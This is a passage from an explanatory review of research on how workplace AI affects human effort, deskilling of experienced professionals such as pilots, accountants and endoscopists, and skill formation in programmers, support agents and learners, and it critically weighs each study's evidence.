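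The difference in correct decisions between these groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The claim that recruiters did better with worse AI is based on a ten-point score that also took account of how confident they were, and the difference in that score was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

Jason Collins (not the sociologist Harry Collins) raises a more basic objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been more accurate if they had always followed it, because it would have scored 85%. They overruled it on about 26% of applications, and by the override formula they were right in only about 30% of those disagreements.

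Jason Collins also doubts the result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well", so the wording might have changed people's behaviour as much as the accuracy did. He is more confident about the effect on time.

A later experiment found the same loss of effort but a different overall result. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but the benefit of the AI's information outweighed the loss of effort. Showing them the AI's full assessment was better than hiding part of it.

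People still did worse than the AI on the statements it was confident about, because they trusted their own opinions too much. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide those and send the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send people some of the statements, but the gain over letting the AI decide everything would be negligible. For this task at least, employers would have good reason to stop paying for checks.

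### Deciding who has the final say

An employer can also encourage effort by giving people more authority. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans consider an employer who must choose whether a person or an AI makes a decision. They assume that the AI's choices fit the employer's interests more closely than the person's do. The person can find out more about the options, but this takes effort, and the person needs a reason to make it.

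In an example with invented numbers, a handler who investigates a claim always finds the best settlement, which is worth 30 to the handler and 100 to the employer. The handler counts the effort of investigating as a loss of 10. Sometimes the AI finds the best settlement unaided, and then the investigation adds nothing.

If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, investigating is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 to the handler, who therefore investigates, and the employer always gets the best settlement. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time, investigating is worth only 6, so the handler doesn't investigate. The employer then gets the best settlement only 80% of the time, and so is better off with the worse AI.

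Who has the final say matters for the same reason. Suppose the AI had it and disregarded the handler's findings half the time. Investigating would then be worth 6 even with the worse AI, so the handler would stop. A biased AI can also give the handler more reason to investigate. If it leans towards settlements that the handler dislikes, the handler gains more from finding evidence against them.

Athey and colleagues conclude that employers who want the person to make an effort are more likely to leave the decision to that person, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

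The example works because a handler who investigates is always right. Dell'Acqua makes the same assumption in the theory behind his experiment, but his recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. Weakening the AI to get more effort from people is pointless if that effort doesn't make them more accurate than the AI.

A proper test would randomly vary both the handlers' authority and the AI's reliability. Half the handlers would make the final decision, while the other half could only object to the AI's decision. Within each half, some would work with a better system and others with a worse one. The theory predicts that handlers with the final say would investigate more. Dell'Acqua varied only reliability, so his experiment did not test this prediction.

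### Choosing which workers stay in practice

An employer who expects the AI to fail occasionally needs people who can take over. Singh, Ghosh and Dai model a firm that chooses how much of the work to route through each worker, which they call engagement. Their two-period model focuses on workers who are less productive than the AI. Engaging these workers lowers output while the AI is working, but when it fails, output depends entirely on their skill.

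Skill changes between periods according to

*change in skill = (1 − p) × [h(φp + γ) − γ] × (A − k)*

where *p* is the chance that the AI fails, *h* is engagement from 0 to 1, *A* is the AI's capability and *k* is the worker's skill. The rate at which workers learn is *φ*, and the rate at which unused skill fades is *γ*. Skill holds steady when *h* equals *γ/(φp + γ)*.

In one of their examples, where *φ* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.3, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time needs engagement of 57% to stay at the same skill level. If the AI fails only 5% of the time, the worker needs 92%, because there are so few failures to practise on. A more reliable AI therefore makes skill harder to maintain and also less useful to the firm.

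If workers can't leave, the firm keeps the least skilled most engaged, because they learn the most from each hour of practice and their pay rises least as a result. It stops engaging a worker once they are good enough to serve as a backup. The firm also cuts engagement as the AI becomes more reliable. A more capable AI doesn't change engagement, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is down.

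The outcome changes if workers can move to an identical firm that pays the same wage for the same skill. Jobs that build skill attract workers, who can expect higher pay later. The firm gains most from the engagement of stronger workers, those just below the AI's level, because it reduces output only slightly and the extra skill is worth more to them. Hands-on work can therefore shift from the weakest workers to the strongest. In this case, a more capable AI increases engagement because workers have more to learn from it.

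Workers' mobility between firms can also reduce training. If workers don't care much about building skill, a firm that trains them gains little in recruitment and may lose the benefit to its rival. In one example, a firm that doesn't engage its workers at all earns more per worker than a rival that engages them fully, 7.732 against 7.465, because it can hire people the rival trained. But the AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, and few insurers would buy software that fails so often.

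The assumption about how skill fades is also questionable. In the model, workers far below the AI's level lose skill fastest, and those at or above it lose none. But an experienced specialist who is better than the AI could surely get worse through lack of practice, and might have the most skill to lose.

To test the model, researchers would need records of who does which tasks by hand, how skilled those people are, and when they change jobs. A law limiting non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival, would provide a useful comparison. If Singh and colleagues are right that firms use skill-building work to compete for staff, firms affected by the law should start giving more of that work to their stronger employees. If they still give most of it to the weakest, they are probably just maintaining a backup.

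## How experienced professionals lose skills

Someone who has priced storm damage for twenty years still has the skill when they start using software to do it. If the skill later fades, it is because the software now does the work that kept them in practice.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how experienced workers lose skills in a 1983 paper called "Ironies of Automation". She was writing mainly about operators in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they can, which are mostly routine. Operators do the remaining tasks, watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the routine work also kept them in practice, and without it their skills decline. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than normal.

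Suppose 57 of a claims handler's 60 daily files are routine, and the software now settles them. These files taught the handler what an ordinary roof repair costs, and so helped them notice a strange one. Losing the routine files may seem unimportant because the handler still sees all three hard ones.

Bainbridge also argued that operators need an up-to-date mental picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Some arrived at least 15 minutes before their shift to start building it. Someone who starts paying attention only when the alarm sounds doesn't have this picture, and will be slow at first even if their skills are intact.

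### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots are in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators, because an autopilot usually controls the plane and a computer does most of the navigation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with all the automation off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the computer's route to refer to.

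The pilots could still fly by hand. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 1 of 48 occasions with the autopilot and 5 of 48 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They had the most trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They missed their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they flew by hand with an automatic throttle and a display that showed them how to move the controls. Without the display they missed it on 2 of 32, so removing more automation didn't steadily make their flying worse.

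Their thinking had suffered more. The pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes when they had to keep track of their position without a map display, work out the next navigational step, or recognise a failed instrument after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. When they navigated without the computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

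Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time with neither the autopilot nor the display. Performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on. Perhaps pilots get some practice by following what the computer is doing. But this is a correlation among 16 volunteers, and nobody had tested them before they began using automation.

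Pilots who stop flying altogether show a similar pattern. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost a good deal of the thinking skills that flying requires. If the same holds for office workers, they have more to lose than pilots, because hardly any of their skill is manual.

Companies rarely take useful software away, so they seldom find out what their staff have forgotten. One exception is a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees, which in 2015 replaced a specialised program that had handled its fixed-asset accounting, including annual depreciation, for over a decade. Under the new general accounting system, accountants had to do much of this work by hand, typically in a spreadsheet. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*,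 found that the accountants had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex procedures.

The researchers call this kind of loss "latent" because it was invisible while the program was running. They held 18 interviews at the company and its former software supplier, but only two of the staff who mentioned the old program in the first interviews worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had measured the accountants' skill beforehand. The accountants also disliked the change, which may have affected how difficult they said the work was.

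Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention a pessimistic view from earlier research, in which the user of such a system becomes a "machine" that does only what the technology tells it. The accountants don't fit this description well. They had forgotten how to do part of their job, but they knew they were likely to make mistakes and complained about it.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later case study by much the same team, is less reassuring. It describes how people who rely on automation grow complacent, pay less attention to the work and its results, and lose skill, and how neither they nor their managers necessarily notice. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that companies have to let obsolete skills go, but considers the loss a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough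 to take over.

Studies of business software don't consistently find that people lose skills. Some of those reviewed in the 2018 paper found that auditors who used decision aids for years knew less about auditing. Others found no deskilling, or found that workers knew less about the task but more about the system. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to lose knowledge when software removes manual work without giving them mental work in its place. That would fit the pilots, who seemed to do better if they kept their minds on the flight.

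### Measuring skill in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy provides firmer numbers because specialists, called endoscopists, do the same procedure thousands of times and clinics record what they find. The endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera out, looking for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the type that can turn into cancer.

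The standard measure of how well an endoscopist does this is the adenoma detection rate:

*adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies*

In the adenoma detection rate, a patient with six adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. The rate also depends heavily on patients' age and sex. Older people and men have more adenomas, so a doctor whose patients get younger will seem to be getting worse.

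Doctors care about the rate because it predicts patients' risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. *The impact of endoscopist performance and patient factors on distal adenoma detection* cites a finding that each one-point rise in the rate goes with a 3% lower risk. If that relation also held when the rate fell, a six-point drop would raise the risk by about 20%.

AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected polyps on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. These trials don't show whether doctors who have been using AI do worse when it is off.

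### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

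Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They did 795 colonoscopies without AI before it was introduced and 648 without it afterwards.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.009 |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
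| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. None of the other changes was statistically significant. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, were found about as often in both periods. This is only mildly reassuring, because they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

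The obvious weakness is the before-and-after design. Budzyń and colleagues didn't include any centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. Zhou thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too, and notes that it isn't clear how the study selected them.

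The centres also got busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been tired or short of time. The best check on this would be the withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, but the study has no data on it.

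Colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, which was higher than the 22.4% they found without it but lower than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. If AI had added about eight points to that earlier rate, as it did in the trials, they would have found adenomas in around 36% of patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI because using it makes doctors worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered both rates.

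We can't distinguish between the two explanations from these figures. The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Among the five women, it fell by 15.1 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%, the same final rate as the men's. With so few doctors, this difference may have more to do with the women's higher starting rate or their particular patients than with their sex. The rate fell at all four centres, and most at the two that had started highest. Some of that could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

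van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, treat the fall as real but don't consider it a reason to retreat from AI. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine.

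### Studies from Japan and Norway

A Japanese study found no such decline over a much longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Half the examination rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched patients on characteristics such as age and sex, which left 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without.

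Okumura and colleagues excluded novices and grouped the other doctors by how often they had found adenomas before the AI was introduced, rather than by experience. Over the three years, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better at working without AI, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

The researchers tracked each group with a running score that compares results with an acceptable standard. The scores came from colonoscopies during the study period, in blocks of 50, according to a conference report on the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). A quick early drop like the one in Poland might be hard to see in such scores. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the better endoscopists might have improved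 just as much, or more, without it.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a different worry about the study. They noticed that doctors had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, but argues that differences between the patients are a likelier explanation, because doctors would be unlikely to miss cancers that averaged about two centimetres across. Either way, the comparison concerns what happens while the AI is on, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill.

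In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian study that they planned in advance. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't need a laboratory test, but doctors judge the size by eye.

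| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors find polyps while they had it. Their detection rate was also higher afterwards than before, largely because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did a bigger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed in any phase. Three of the six found polyps less often after AI than before, and three more often.

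This study also lacked a group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors are a better comparison with the Polish ones, but AI didn't help them even when it was on. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose skill.

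### How the three studies fit together

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they appear to. Both studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding something after exposure to AI with the odds before, so 1 means no change. It was 0.69 in Poland (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegians (0.76 to 1.12). An odds ratio of about 0.8, a modest loss, falls within both intervals, although the two studies counted different things.

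Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unassisted performance didn't decline over three years. The timing explanation works only if the Japanese doctors adapted after an early drop or differed from the Polish doctors in some other way.

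Together, the studies provide no good evidence that experienced endoscopists permanently lose skill by using AI. Their performance may fall in the short term, but the Polish study is the only direct evidence of this. Sánchez is similarly cautious about the Polish result but doesn't weigh the other two studies. Researchers could learn more by introducing AI at a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics, then comparing how doctors in the two halves perform without it.

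### Lost ability or less effort

Even if AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Finding a polyp takes two steps, because the doctor has to look at it and then recognise it:

*chance of finding a polyp = v·k*

Here *v* is the chance that the doctor brings the polyp into view and looks at it, and *k* is the chance that the doctor then recognises it. With *v* at 80% and *k* at 90%, the doctor finds 72% of polyps. If the doctor gets less thorough and *v* drops to 64%, the figure falls to about 58%. It falls by the same amount if the doctor is just as thorough but *k* drops to 72%. The detection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a doctor has become less thorough or worse at recognising polyps.

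A fall within three months seems more likely to come from less effort than from lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which describes effort more than ability. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp might search less widely when it is off.

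van de Sande and colleagues offer a less gloomy possibility, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable AI may spend less attention on spotting polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a polyp. They would then be worse at one part of the job when the AI is off, but might be better at another. The Polish study didn't measure those other parts.

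The pilots and accountants are more convincing examples of lost ability. The pilots knew that researchers were grading them, so they had good reason to try, and they still struggled to navigate. The accountants had to get the figures right and found the work hard. Neither study measured ability before the automation, but low effort is a poor explanation for either result.

Researchers could distinguish lost skill from reduced effort in colonoscopy by showing doctors recorded procedures and paying them for each polyp they find. All the doctors would see the same parts of the bowel, and the payment would encourage them to look carefully. Doctors who did as well as before on the recordings but worse with patients would probably need a reason to search harder, such as regular feedback on their detection rate. Doctors who also did worse on the recordings would need practice.

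### Practising without AI

The usual proposal for preserving skills is to turn the AI off from time to time. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't realistic. In a letter, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work or simulation without AI and keeping separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. These ideas are sensible, but neither Bainbridge nor van de Sande and colleagues tested them.

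The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect, mixed evidence. In Poland, doctors did 47% of the colonoscopies in the second period without AI, far more practice than anyone proposes, and the detection rate still fell. In Japan, half the rooms had no AI and performance did not decline. If the Polish fall was real, practice without AI is not enough on its own to prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback, since they usually don't find out when they miss a polyp.

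Turning AI off can also harm patients. In the Japanese study, doctors found adenomas in 40.5% of patients when they used AI and 32.4% when they didn't, a difference of about eight patients per hundred. Doctors can avoid this harm by practising on recordings, or by keeping the AI's marks hidden until they have finished inspecting a section of bowel, then viewing them while they can still go back.

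A claims office could do something similar by having handlers price a few roofs each week before they see the software's figure. To find out whether this protects their skills, the insurer would have to give the exercise to a random half of its handlers and test everyone without the software at the start and a year later. The test should include some unusual roofs, because Casner's pilots kept the routine movements but had trouble working out where they were.

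## How AI use affects the learning of new skills

A trainee who joins an insurance claims office after it adopts AI software can price a storm-damaged roof on the first morning by copying the software's estimate. The estimate may be as good as an experienced adjuster's, and the letter to the customer looks the same whether or not the trainee has learned anything about roofs.

### Why finishing a task may teach little

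People learn to price roofs by looking at photographs, guessing, finding out that they were wrong and working out why. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes how lawyers, radiologists and economists built their intuition the same way, by working through cases unaided and making mistakes. AI can supply the price, so a trainee can complete the task without getting that practice.

*skill afterwards = skill at the start + what the practice taught*

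This calculation leaves out the quality of the work the trainee produces with AI, so researchers test people without AI. Because nearly all beginners improve, a trainee who uses AI may get better at pricing roofs and still end up less skilled than they would have been otherwise. This makes never-skilling harder to notice than the loss of skill in experienced staff, who can remember what they used to be able to do.

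### Engineers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

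The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them this skill. People need it to check code that an AI has written.

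Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so the result seems to apply to anyone learning something new, not just people early in their careers.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
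|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

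People who used the assistant to understand the code learned about as much as those who had no assistant. Asking only about concepts looks like the best approach, since the seven people who did this also finished slightly sooner than the average programmer without AI. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious enough to ask why the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway, and someone who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that these habits caused the differences in scores.

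The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later. Many programmers now use coding agents, which can make whole changes to a program with little input. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with these, because writing a question for a chatbot at least makes them think about the problem. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding.

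*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said they searched documentation, stepped through code with a debugger and talked problems through with colleagues less often when they programmed with AI. They reported solving hard problems independently about as often as before. These are impressions, but a beginner might learn a lot from the activities that declined.

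Even people who have agreed to work without AI may find it hard to resist. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in simpler tasks in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some participants could consult GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

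| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI access / none | Skipped: earlier AI access / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand with problems to solve alone. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment found clear differences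 in both measures, but with far fewer people.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI, and skipped 5%.

This is some evidence that hints are harmless and answers are not, but the people who asked for hints may also have differed in ability or motivation from those who asked for answers. Such differences probably affected another of the study's results. The 12% who had access to AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, whereas the group without access solved 77%. Both groups worked without AI, so it can hardly explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more motivated, even though the groups had done about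 equally well on three easy problems at the start.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers start to find ordinary effort unreasonably slow. That may be right, but participants earned the same amount whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and a trainee at work usually has more reason to keep trying. The researchers also tested people immediately after taking the AI away, so the effect might be irritation that wears off within hours.

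### When help costs something

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how many points participants lost for requesting help. They gave 124 people puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Participants worked alone at first, then had a 20-minute phase in which some could request help, then worked alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

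People asked for help an average of 6.67 times at the lower price and 3.33 times at the higher one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test with *p* below 0.10).

All three groups got faster with practice. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group with no help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and none passes the same lenient test. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but those who had been offered cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help.

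Wu and colleagues also estimated how each person's underlying ability had changed, using both speed and accuracy. Improvement was predicted, though only weakly, by the share of time people spent working on their own before asking for help, and not by the number of requests they made. This fits the common advice to try a problem before asking for the answer. But the researchers didn't assign people to try first, so the more persistent participants may have been better learners.

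### Support staff who improved even during outages

The best evidence that AI can teach people comes from a workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024). It covered 5,172 human customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. A tool built on GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

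The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people were available to train staff to use it. Agents on the same team therefore got it at different times. The researchers compared the change in each agent's work after they got the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it, allowing for length of service.

On average, the tool increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from a base of about two. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, and the most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly. Agents who had the tool from their first day were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

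To check whether agents had learned from the tool or were only relying on it, the researchers looked at chats during outages, when technical faults stopped the suggestions. These chats were still about 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents had the tool. If the agents had only been relying on it, they should have returned to their old speed or become slower. Agents who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been originally, but those who had used it for three months were.

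The agents who gained had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the tool. We would expect this if people learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded, though agents again chose how closely to follow them.

The outage result is less certain than the rest of the study because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter with the tool on, and seem to have been even shorter during outages. It is hard to see why losing the tool would make agents faster, so the chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers also had no record of whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem, so some of the shorter ones may have left customers needing to come back.

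High-skilled and low-skilled agents also wrote more alike when they had the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to score how similar the two groups' chats were in meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. That difference is bigger than it sounds, because even a single agent's chats from different months scored only about 0.67. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than high-skilled agents did, so the score rose mostly because they began to write more like the high-skilled agents.

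However, these agents wrote most of this text with the tool on, and the tool had suggested some of it. Novices' messages became more like an expert's, but the novices may not have been able to write them alone. The convergence also doesn't show whether people pick up AI's wording in their own speech and writing.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found that AI suggestions helped the weakest support agents most. Customers gave lower ratings to the agents who had been best before the tool was introduced, and were more likely to come back to them with the same problem. The study does not establish whether any agents learned anything lasting.

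### Why some people learn from AI and others don't

The support agents had months to learn, while the programmers and puzzle-solvers had less than an hour. That could explain some of the difference, but the kind of work they did probably matters more.

A good example reveals more of some skills than of others. When an expert support agent asks a customer two questions before proposing a solution, a novice who sees the questions has seen most of the skill and can try it in the next chat. Finished code reveals much less about how to find mistakes in code that doesn't work, which is what programmers who had used AI were worst at in the Trio quiz. Shen and Tamkin cite a similar result for business consultants without technical training, who could do data-science tasks with AI but not after it was taken away.

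Seeing good examples repeatedly isn't enough to learn a skill, though. People who copied answers to fraction problems saw many correct solutions and still did worse later. The support agents also got feedback, because customers reacted to each message within minutes.

The effect of AI on learning also depends on what kind of teaching it replaces. Before the support agents had the AI tool, they had a short weekly session with a manager, who often told them to be quicker without explaining how. Almost any specific suggestion would have been an improvement. By contrast, Liu's participants without AI saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong, and Trio programmers without AI saw error messages as soon as their code failed. That kind of feedback is good for learning, and people who asked an AI for the answer missed out on it.

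The support agents also got regular practice without AI, although nobody had planned this. The tool made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and when it did make suggestions, agents used only 38% of them on average.

Finally, the support study measured speed, while the Trio quiz measured understanding. Nobody tested the support agents on why their solutions worked, and they might have done badly on such a test.

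These differences can't be the whole explanation, because experiments with similar tests have also had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In another experiment, by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.

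Explanations are often associated with better learning, but nearly always among people who chose to ask for them. An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Liu's paper cites, comes closer to showing that the type of help matters, because the researchers decided what kind of help students could get. GPT-4 made high-school students worse at maths once they had to work without it, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

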